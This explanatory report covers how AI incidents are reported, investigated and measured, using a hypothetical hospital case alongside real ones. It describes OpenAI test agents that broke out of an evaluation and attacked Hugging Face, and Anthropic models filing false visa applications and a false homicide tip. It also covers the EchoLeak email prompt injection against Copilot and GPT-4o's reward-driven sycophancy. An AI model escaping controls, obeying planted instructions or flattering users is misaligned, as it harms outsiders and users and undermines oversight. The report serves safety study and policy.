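OpenAI notified the EU, according to a GovAI policy brief that links to a recording from the Commission's audiovisual service. This is unsurprising, because the code of practice's 5-day category covers a cyberattack on another company even if nobody is injured. But the notification doesn't show that the law required it, since a company may report as a precaution. The Commission also confirmed the German wiki report, which is separate evidence that OpenAI uses this channel.

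The October practices fit this case well but came too late to apply to it. OpenAI had told the agents to hack within the test, but they left the test and attacked an outside company. Under the federal scheme, OpenAI could still have chosen to tell nobody in government about the control failure.

The public learned what happened because Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI then identified its own agents as the attackers, and OpenAI allowed an outside investigation. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident.

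### GovAI's recommendations and the case against wider duties

GovAI uses the Hugging Face case to argue that current laws fail both to bring incidents to light and to make anyone learn from them. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
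4. require more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever was running it;
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports;
7. require developers to plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

This case most clearly supports the third and fourth. The investigators' agreement shows what an inquiry can lack when the company under investigation sets its scope. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, but an attorney general looks for broken laws rather than the reasons a safeguard failed. On attribution, Hugging Face detected and shut out the intruder days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

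The second recommendation would change less than it seems, at least in California. SB 53 already covers models under test unless the evaluation was designed to produce the deception. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law mainly because the harm was too small and the deception clause was too demanding. Extending the law to every internal test would still not have required a report of the attack unless those two requirements were also relaxed.

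Wider duties would mean more reports and so more work for companies, possibly in the days when their engineers should be containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers can reduce this work by asking for a short notice first and the details after the event is over, and by letting companies report less urgent events periodically. They would keep the narrow definitions for the more burdensome disclosures. This seems a better way to limit the work than leaving near misses out of the law, provided that the notices are short.

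A second drawback is that companies might look less hard for problems. If a duty to report begins only when a company assesses a risk or finds a failure, the company can avoid the duty by skipping the assessment. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum level of risk assessment and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. The minimum requirement matters more, because anonymity is little use to a company that wants no record at all.

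Reports can also leak. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could reveal trade secrets or help someone else's agent escape, so wider reporting duties need confidentiality rules. But strict secrecy can keep reports from officials who could act on them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, and that states often lack the expertise to judge national security risks. A report to an agency that cannot act on it burdens the company nearly as much as a useful one but helps nobody. Arnold and Llerena therefore want states to pass reports to officials who can use them, and note that the EU Act already allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

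Nobody knows yet which events are worth reporting, so a legislature that writes a long list into a statute may find it out of date within a year. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the list by regulation, which is faster than amending the statute but gives officials more power over companies.

Some of the industry now accepts that the law should cover more. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description, but the visa applications and false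 homicide tip from Anthropic's models do not, because the models submitted them through public web forms.

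## Finding the causes of an incident

After the bleed, the hospital's managers could point out that a nurse didn't notice a warning was missing, and the software firm could point out that omissions became more common after the model update. Both could be right, so an investigator has to work out how the two problems are related and which one to fix.

A trigger is the event that sets off an incident. In this case, it was the note of 2 December, which went out without its warning. A contributing factor is a condition that helped bring about the incident, alone or with others, such as the nurse's oversight or the lack of an automatic check against the medication chart. People use "root cause" to mean the underlying factor that explains the rest and whose removal would prevent the incident and others like it.

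### Why safety engineers distrust the single root cause

To find a root cause, investigators often ask "why?" about five times in a row. Suppose a patient bled because the family doctor didn't know to watch for bleeding. The doctor didn't know because the note had no warning. The warning was still missing because a nurse was in a hurry, and the nurse was in a hurry because the ward was short of staff. But an investigator who asked why the AI assistant left the warning out of the note would arrive at an update to its model. Both chains are sound, so the root cause an investigator finds depends on which question they ask.

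Many safety engineers doubt that accidents have one root cause. *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, by the software engineer Tian Pan (2026), follows the accident researcher Richard Cook, who held that an accident has several contributors, each necessary but none enough alone. For example, if an AI assistant leaves something out of a patient's note, the omission can injure the patient only if the nurse who checks the note also misses it.

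A thorough inquiry can find many contributors to an incident. Carl Macrae's 2022 study of reports on the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which describes the study, notes that this depth was possible because transport regulators had published their investigations. Most AI incidents have no such reports.

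The term "root cause" is still sometimes useful. Calling a faulty server setting the root cause of the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers does little harm, although it doesn't explain why the characters kept appearing for more than a week.

The chain of questions is less useful for language models. An earlier post on Pan's site, tianpan.co (2026), observes that the chain soon ends with the answer that the model predicted this output from this input. That is true of every output, good or bad, so it does not explain the incident.

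### A fault tree for the missing warning

An analyst who draws a fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards through the events that could produce it. If several events must all happen, the analyst joins them with an AND gate. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. A small tree for the discharge notes might look like this:

- **Patient injured for lack of a warning** (AND: all three must happen)
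  - The assistant leaves the warning out (OR)
    - The model drops it
    - The software fails to pass the medication list to the model
  - Nurses miss the omission (OR)
    - Nobody compares the note with the chart
    - Somebody compares them and overlooks the gap
  - The patient has a bleed that the warning would have prevented or limited

If the events are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. Suppose the assistant omits the warning from 3 in 10,000 notes, nurses miss 1 omission in 10, and 1 missed omission in 20 injures the patient:

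0.0003 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000015

That is 1.5 injuries per million notes.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, because the assistant's notes are fluent and well organised, and nurses may be less inclined to suspect a gap in them. If nurses miss half the omissions, the tree gives 7.5 injuries per million, five times as many. The correct figure for the nurses is the share of omissions they miss in this assistant's notes, not the share they missed when doctors wrote the notes.

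| Situation | Omissions per 10,000 notes | Share that nurses miss | Injuries per million notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 3 | 1 in 10 | 1.5 |
| Polished notes lower the nurses' guard | 3 | 1 in 2 | 7.5 |
| The firm returns to the earlier model | 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| An automatic check removes 90% of omissions first | 0.3 | 1 in 10 | 0.15 |
| A better model halves omissions, and nurses come to trust it | 1.5 | 1 in 2 | 3.75 |

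In the last row, the assistant makes half as many mistakes, but the hospital has two and a half times as many injuries. The row for the automatic check also depends on the nurses and the check catching mistakes independently, and nurses who know about the check may look less carefully.

The hospital could compare the tree with what happened. In the 40,000 notes after the update, a rate of 1.5 injuries per million would produce at least one injury about 6% of the time, and a rate of 7.5 per million about 26% of the time. The bleed therefore favours the higher rate, but only weakly, because it is a single event. The nurses' record of catching 11 of 12 omissions seems to favour the lower rate. The count of 12 is complete in this invented case, but a real hospital would know only about omissions that a nurse caught or that hurt somebody. To estimate how many others went uncaught and did no harm,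 it would have to recheck a sample of old notes against the charts.

### Looking at control and feedback

Fault trees work best when parts break. They are weaker when every part works as intended but the combination is still unsafe, or when people change their behaviour over time. Systems-based methods start with who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies one of these methods to advanced AI. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find out how a complex system can become unsafe. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and map the system's controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive. They then ask whether omitting each action, taking it at the wrong time or stopping it too soon could be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do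 any of these.

At the hospital, such a map would show that the model company can change the model without telling the software firm. It would also show that managers ask nurses to check every note but don't give them more time when the number of notes rises. When a nurse corrects a note, the firm doesn't find out. No component is broken in any of these cases, so a fault tree could easily omit them.

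This kind of map gives no injury rate, and it can produce a long list of weaknesses with little guidance on which to fix first. The two methods therefore work well together, because the map adds branches the analyst might have missed and the tree shows which ones matter most. Mylius reports that the leading AI companies have all published safety frameworks, but that none describes in detail a structured method for identifying hazards.

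### Three kinds of factor in AI agents

Agents raise further questions because they use tools and encounter material their developers never saw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a company's practices down to a pilot's error. In its framework, system and contextual factors make a failure more likely, and cognitive errors are the last step before the incident.

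| Factor | What it covers | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | Those instructions, logs from the connecting code, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information the agent meets | The user's request, the pages or emails the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
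| Cognitive | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

The model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three kinds of factor. The exact model version and its settings are also relevant, and investigators need them to reconstruct the event.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four cognitive errors with an assistant that adds online payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation) or misinterpret subscriptions as one-off payments (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision), or forget to handle errors (action). "Cognitive" describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The model's written reasoning can help identify the flaw, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

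Their main case is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could fill in all three kinds of factor from public information, but only roughly:

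- **System:** Copilot's filters caught neither the malicious email nor the leak, but the design of those filters is secret.
- **Contextual:** an attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read, but outsiders know little about which wordings worked.
- **Cognitive:** Copilot either mistook the hidden command for a user's request or recognised it and obeyed anyway.

The two possibilities in the last item call for different repairs. If Copilot misidentified the source of the instructions, Microsoft should mark outside text more clearly. If Copilot identified the source correctly and followed the instructions anyway, the model needs different training. Only the activity logs and the model's reasoning could help to show which happened, and Microsoft hasn't published them. The framework therefore produces hypotheses that outsiders often can't confirm.

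Ezell and colleagues admit that their list is incomplete and that researchers still understand little about how agents fail. The categories can also overlap, since a badly chosen training goal is both part of the system and a poor description of the task. A more serious gap for the hospital is that the framework centres on the agent and has no obvious place for a nurse's tiredness. This matters because *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found from AI Incident Database records that model errors and failures of human oversight can occur together.

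### Several causes of the over-agreeable GPT-4o

An explanation of an incident can grow from one cause to many, as OpenAI's did after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. On 29 April, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it published a longer account that also covered its tests and its decision to launch.

The training explanation involves reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had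 been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and used words such as "may" and "likely". A firmer answer would require an experiment, such as training eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination of the three changes, and measuring sycophancy in each. That would show whether one change was mostly responsible or whether the changes caused the problem in combination. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment.

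The evidence about testing is firmer, because the company knew which tests it had run. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test covered it. The user trial measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward signal had trained it for much the same thing, so the trial was a poor independent check. Whatever produced the error also made it harder to notice, just as polished notes make nurses a poor check on the assistant.

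The remaining safeguard was the expert testers who had doubts, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call".

An engineer might say the root cause was the reward signal, a test designer might say it was the missing evaluation, and a manager might say it was the decision to launch. Fixing the missing evaluation is probably the most useful, because a good test for sycophancy would catch it whatever change in training had caused it. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

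This is a company's account of its own mistake, and no outsider has checked it against internal records. The company admits several things that companies would prefer to hide, which makes those parts more believable. The explanation of the training is uncertain and most needs an independent test.

### Asking a language model for the cause

Few organisations have the resources to analyse every incident in this much detail. In a 2024 project, Mylius used language models to read incident reports and infer potential causes, a method that Sidhu and colleagues describe as fault-tree analysis. If a model did this for hundreds of reports, researchers could see which causes recur.

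The accuracy of such proposals is hard to measure. Pittaras and McGregor note that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, so there is usually no known correct answer to compare with. Mylius presented his approach as useful only to people who keep its shortcomings in mind.

The closest measurement for AI incidents is the June 2026 pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. All eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus on causal labels more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. But those labels cover only entity, intent and timing, so a model could get all three right without identifying why the system failed.

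Research on ordinary software faults gives more reason for caution. *Grounded or Guessing?*, a study from the University of Waterloo, tested how well openly available language models trace faults in cloud systems to their source. It catalogued 16 common kinds of reasoning failure, some of which predict whether the final answer is correct. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a more modest use, where the model suggests further sub-causes and a human analyst stays in charge of the fault tree.

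That division of labour suits the hospital's case. A language model given only the hospital's first report, which names a nurse's mistake as the suspected factor, would probably suggest tiredness or poor training. It might also suggest a model update, but nothing in the report would show how likely that was. The suggestion would be useful only if somebody then checked the version history.

### When the failure won't happen again

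Investigators usually test a suspected cause by trying to reproduce the failure. Pan describes an AI agent that told a customer a refund had gone through when it hadn't. The engineers replayed the conversation from a full record, but the agent answered correctly nine times out of ten, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

If an input fails one time in ten, a single replay will look normal 90% of the time, and engineers need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. Pan therefore recommends explaining why the failure rate was high and reporting how far a repair lowered it, for example from 4% to 0.3%. Engineers would need about 1,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.3%.

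A replay also needs the same model, settings and inputs, which may belong to different companies. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that varying outputs were a problem and that suppliers may control the technical records. They wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. A hospital has the most bargaining power to get such terms before it buys the assistant.

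Even a perfect set of replays may not show why a particular note has an omission. Suppose tests confirm that the update raised omissions from 2 to 3 per 10,000 notes, adding new ones without preventing any old ones. The update would then have caused about a third of the omissions that followed it, or 4 of the 12, but nobody could tell which 4. The chance that it caused the omission before the bleed would be about one in three. Saying that the update caused this injury would probably be wrong, but going back to the earlier model would still prevent about a third of future omissions.

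### Incidents with more than one system

The hospital's case involves one AI system and several people. Suppose the family doctor also uses AI software, which reads incoming notes and raises an alert whenever it finds a warning. The assistant's note lists the blood thinner but omits the warning, so the software raises no alert, and the doctor, who relies on the alerts, doesn't read the list. The assistant's provider could argue that without the software, the doctor might have read the list and spotted the drug, while the software's provider could argue that a complete note would have raised an alert.

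Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't allow for such cases. They read it as assuming that one system fails on one occasion and causes one incident. Two of their examples don't fit that assumption:

- Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market began reacting to each other, and prices rose without any explicit agreement. If every station's software matches a price cut at once, none of them gains by cutting.
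- In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes.

In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers split their work into tasks for Claude that looked harmless. One system did the work, but no single task was clearly an incident.

Their criticism applies more to the guidance than to the Act itself. The Act covers serious harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", which can include harm with several contributors. But a provider has to report only once it finds a likely causal link to its own system, so two providers with partial evidence could each reasonably decide that the other should report. The guidance is apparently still a draft, so the Commission could change the wording.

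There is a case for keeping the reporting rule simple. Someone has to be responsible for filing the report, and if the duty covered every harmful interaction, an ordinary rise in fuel prices could count as an AI incident. A workable compromise would be for each provider to report its own part when its system plausibly contributed, with a shared incident number linking the reports. An authority would then have to combine the evidence, because neither provider could demand the other's logs.

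### Explaining and blaming

An explanation of the bleed should show what would make another one less likely. Deciding blame means asking whether somebody failed in a duty, which often requires different evidence. Engineers only need to know that going back to the earlier model would reduce omissions, but a court might ask whether the update probably caused this patient's injury. If the chance that it did is one in three, the answer would be no.

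Organisations that confuse the two tend to look for one culprit. Surfing Complexity's *My favorite developer productivity research method that nobody uses*, a blog post about software companies, describes a kind of accountability in which one person must own the follow-up work after a failure. This gives people a reason to name one faulty component every time, because a component has an owner. A problem in how two components interact may go unrepaired because nobody owns it. At the hospital, it is easier to name the nurse who missed the omission than the missing link between the model company and the ward.

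The opposite mistake is to list so many contributing factors that nobody is held responsible for any of them. A company that skipped an obvious safety test could describe the resulting incident as a complex interaction of factors. Patients are entitled to know whether somebody was negligent, and the threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful.

The best approach is to investigate causes separately from penalties, as in US aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board looks for causes and leaves penalties to others. ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a similar body. Its five members would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies, and would have no power to regulate. Separation does not remove all the tension between finding causes and assigning blame, because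 facts that come out in one inquiry can still help a plaintiff in another.

### Whether findings lead to fixes

An investigation helps future patients only if somebody acts on it. Richards and colleagues looked for evidence of such action in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged responses to 48 of them, but most of the tagged reports described reactions from victims and lawmakers, or companies' replies to journalists. Some of those replies shifted the blame. For example, when a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

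Only five reports were official responses that companies had volunteered. They covered incidents such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist messages and a security robot colliding with a toddler. The companies said they intended to improve, but not what they had learned or would do differently. This is good evidence that the public learns little from companies after an incident, but weaker evidence that companies repair nothing, since they can fix a fault without announcing it.

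Newer studies seem to disagree about how often anybody responds to an AI incident. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents for responses, and found them in 6,893 (71%). But *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that in 972 of 1,213 recorded incidents (80%), nobody stopped the system in any way, and either it kept running or the harm ended on its own.

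The figures measure different things. Popchanovska and colleagues count apologies, lawsuits and denials of responsibility as responses, so their 71% greatly overstates how often harm was repaired. *The Law of Stop* counts only stops, but a company can correct a system without shutting it down. Sometimes there is nothing left to stop, as when a scam call ended before the victim complained. Neither study shows how often a response prevented a similar incident.

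Companies may also fix too little. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' financial disclosures, points out that a company usually corrects one failure in one system, even though its other systems may have the same kind of risk. The self-driving car company Cruise made a broader correction after an accident in October 2023, when it recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. In the hospital case, the equivalent would be for the software firm to correct the assistant for every customer, and for the model company to warn other firms whose products summarise medical records.

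The fix also has to address the cause. Hoffmann notes that performance standards and testing can reduce AI errors but won't make up for the limits of human oversight. A better model would not make the nurses more alert, and the model would still omit things however well the nurses were trained. An automatic check against the medication chart would catch omissions from any version of the model, so it is probably the best single fix.

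The hospital would still have to find out whether the repair worked. At the old rate of 3 omissions per 10,000 notes, there is a 5% chance that 10,000 notes would contain none. The hospital would therefore need about 10,000 complete notes in a row before it could be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen. Somebody would have to verify those notes without relying on the automatic check, because a note with an omission that the check missed would be counted as complete.

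## Telling more dangerous systems from more widely used ones

To find out whether its repair worked, the hospital has to look at omissions per note, because the bare number of omissions also depends on how many notes it writes. More generally, the number of recorded incidents can rise for three reasons. The system may do harm more often each time somebody uses it, people may use it more, or people may report more of the harm it does. Exposure means how much opportunity for harm there was, such as notes written or miles driven, and harm per exposure is the harm divided by that amount. The three factors multiply:

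recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm that people report

Omissions at the hospital rose sixfold after the model update, from 2 to 12, because the number of notes rose fourfold and omissions per note rose 1.5-fold. This assumes that every omission was logged. If nurses had reported only half of the omissions before the update and all of them afterwards, because the hospital had introduced a shorter form, logged omissions would have risen twelvefold, from 1 to 12.

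Writers on AI safety often quote incident counts without separating these factors. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report that counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as evidence that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can check its safety. The counts don't show this, though it may be true. They grew by about 55% a year, so if AI use had doubled each year, incidents per use would have fallen by more than a fifth annually.

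*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, and that this holds when the assumptions change. But its incident index, which the report calls very noisy, adds together harms that happened, misuse that companies blocked, and allegations in lawsuits. Its usage index mostly measures consumer products, although the report is mainly concerned with companies' use of agents. The ratio of the two indexes therefore gives little idea of whether any particular system is getting safer.

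### What counts as an opportunity for harm

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, proposes narrower questions. An analyst has to specify the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The analyst then asks how many risk events happen in each period among the subjects with that opportunity.

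The hospital's rates of 2 and 3 omissions per 10,000 notes count all notes, but most patients don't take blood thinners, so most notes didn't need the warning. Suppose that 800 of the first 10,000 notes were for patients on blood thinners, and that the hospital then opened a heart ward, so that 4,800 of the next 40,000 were. The assistant would have omitted the warning from 2 of those 800 notes before the update and from 12 of those 4,800 after it, a rate of 25 per 10,000 both times. The apparent worsening would have come entirely from the change in patients.

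The same problem affects chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured how often real chatbot conversations had the potential to undermine users' grasp of their situation. The most common severe kind, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried minimal risk. If many more programmers started using a chatbot, its average risk per conversation would fall, even if it treated troubled users exactly as before. To measure the risk to troubled users, an analyst has to count only their conversations.

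Data is harder to find for narrower questions, because companies publish their total number of users far more often than the number of people in a particular kind of trouble. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest loosening a question when a database contains many incidents that match it partly but few that match it fully.

### From estimates to a category

The analyst next estimates harm and exposure for two successive periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

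1. An authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources and stand-in measures into an estimate.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates, so excellent crash data can't make up for a guess about mileage. Software that searches the incident databases for a minimum amount of harm also doesn't classify a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. Under that rule, the hospital couldn't classify its own trend because it had only 2 omissions before the update. That seems right, since chance could easily have produced the rise.

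The two trends together determine a category. Suppose ten hospitals use the same assistant and pool their records, which initially show 20 omissions in 100,000 notes, or 2 per 10,000.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Second period at the ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Up | Up | 120 omissions in 400,000 notes (3 per 10,000) |
| Mitigating | Up | Down | 60 in 400,000 (1.5 per 10,000) |
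| Concentrating | Down | Up | 20 in 50,000 (4 per 10,000) |
| Receding | Down | Down | 5 in 50,000 (1 per 10,000) |
| Unclassifiable | Unclear, or too close to call | Unclear, or too close to call | Nobody knows how many notes the assistant wrote |

The label "mitigating" can mislead. The assistant left warnings out of a smaller share of its notes, but omissions in that row tripled from 20 to 60, so more patients went home without a warning. Mengesha and colleagues say that a category doesn't determine priorities. They also worry that officials could use "receding" or "unclassifiable" as an excuse to do nothing.

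The method uses a simulation to account for uncertainty in the estimates. For each of the four quantities (harm and exposure in each period), the analyst gives a best estimate and an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. The simulation draws many random sets of values and classifies each one, treating a change of less than about 5% as flat. It then moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable" if the direction of either trend differs between draws.

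The simulation counts a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is flat, which looks like a mistake. Suppose the number of people exposed to a scam stays the same for two years while the number of victims triples. That is unusually clear evidence that the scam has become more harmful, but the simulation can't classify it. The simpler version of the method, without random draws, classifies flat exposure with rising harm per exposure as "escalating", which makes more sense.

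### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study examines conversations in which people in the US seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
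| Bad replies per conversation (harm per exposure) | 60% | About 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm grew by a factor of 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.67 / 3). The paper prints this division in the wrong order, but its classification is consistent with the correct order. The simulation results were 58.6% "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating".

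The weights, including the 58.6% for mitigating, already reflect the adjustment for disagreement. Working backwards through the formula gives about 82% of the random draws as mitigating, 14% as escalating and 4% as too close to call, so most of the "unclassifiable" weight comes from the adjustment.

A more serious problem is where the harm figure comes from. Mengesha and colleagues didn't count bad replies. They took their estimate of exposure and multiplied it by an assumed share of bad replies. Dividing harm by exposure then simply returns that share:

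harm per exposure = (exposure × share of bad replies) / exposure = share of bad replies

The estimated number of chatbot users does not affect the trend in harm per exposure. If the true exposure in 2025 was 24 million conversations, the harm would be 8 million and the ratio would still be a third.

The simulation doesn't account for this because it draws harm and exposure independently. It can pair 24 million conversations with 4 million bad replies, which makes the ratio look half as large, even though the calculation behind the estimates rules out that pair. The uncertainty about exposure should cancel in the ratio but doesn't, so the result looks less certain than it should. But the simulation also doesn't test whether the assumed shares are accurate, and the whole result depends on them.

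The assumed share is 60% from January 2024 to July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues base the later decline on OpenAI's figures for its own models, which they extend to all chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update on 3 October 2025 to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version.

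These percentages come from test cases that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If the assumed shares are too high by the same proportion in both years, the trend still holds but the estimate of 4 million bad replies is too high.

Other figures from OpenAI support the direction of the change and disagree about its size:

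- The company estimated that unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in actual use.
- Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.
- In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on a test about users' intent to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11% on one about instructions for self-harm. Those are falls of 47% and 44%.

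Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so some of this difference reflects disagreement about what a good reply is. All the figures come from the company that makes the product, and most of them compare two versions released seven weeks apart. None of them measures how often chatbots failed in 2024. If the earlier models had failed only 23% of the time, as the August version did on OpenAI's test, the whole fall would be due to an update that was in use for the last three months of 2025.

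The result does not depend heavily on applying OpenAI's figures to other companies. If ChatGPT handled half the conversations and every other chatbot went on failing 60% of the time, the overall share of bad replies in 2025 would be about 47%, and harm per exposure would still have fallen to 0.78 of its 2024 level. To cancel the fall, the other chatbots would have needed to fail about 87% of the time. "Mitigating" is therefore probably the right category if the 60% is roughly correct, but the evidence for that figure is the weakest part of the study.

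A yearly average also hides changes within the year. The method assumes that trends move steadily in one direction, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that it misses a spike that reverses within one period. The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025, was such a spike, and it occurred in months for which the study assumes a constant 60%.

### What the databases add

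The incident databases had almost no effect on this result. They supply a minimum, but even the highest count that the 2025 records could support is far below 4 million.

The trend would have looked different from the databases alone. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but only threefold, from 2 to 6, when safety tests and general accounts are excluded. Similar filtering left only 3 of the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025.

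Even the cleaned counts, 2 cases in 2024 and 6 in 2025, are too small to interpret. If journalists had reported the same number of cases in both years on average, at least six of the eight would still fall in 2025 by chance about 14% of the time. The records are consistent with a threefold rise in harm, the estimated 67% rise, or no rise. The rule for abstaining applies here too, because 2024 had only 2 cases.

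Reporting probably changed as well. Several families of people who died sued chatbot companies, and the lawsuits drew wide coverage. After that, journalists who heard of a similar death had more reason to ask whether a chatbot was involved. The method can handle under-reporting if the share of incidents reported stays about the same from year to year, because a constant share cancels out of the trend, but it can't correct for increased reporting caused by news interest.

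### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars should be an easier case, because US companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The harm figure comes from those reports and the exposure figure from estimates of mileage. Neither is computed from the other, so it is appropriate for the simulation to draw them independently.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the US in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported incidents fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the probability of "mitigating" in the simulation was 91%. Total incidents still nearly doubled because mileage more than tripled. A full account would also subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

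The mileage figures are estimates based on an industry association's totals and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. In another calculation on the same question, Mengesha and colleagues put the mileage at 78 million and 156 million. On those figures, exposure doubled while harm grew by about 85%, so harm per mile fell by about 8%, compared with more than 40% in the first calculation. Both results count as "mitigating", but a regulator might treat an 8% improvement differently from a 40% one.

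The reporting rules also changed halfway through the comparison. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 ended most duplicate reports of the same crash and added a damage threshold for less severe crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to report minor crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, unless the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The agency wanted to filter out many cases in which another driver struck a stationary car.

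Part of the fall in reported incidents per mile may therefore be a fall in reporting. A fairer comparison would use only crashes that companies had to report throughout both years, such as those that killed someone or sent someone to hospital. There are fewer of these, so the result would be noisier, but the change in the rules would distort it much less.

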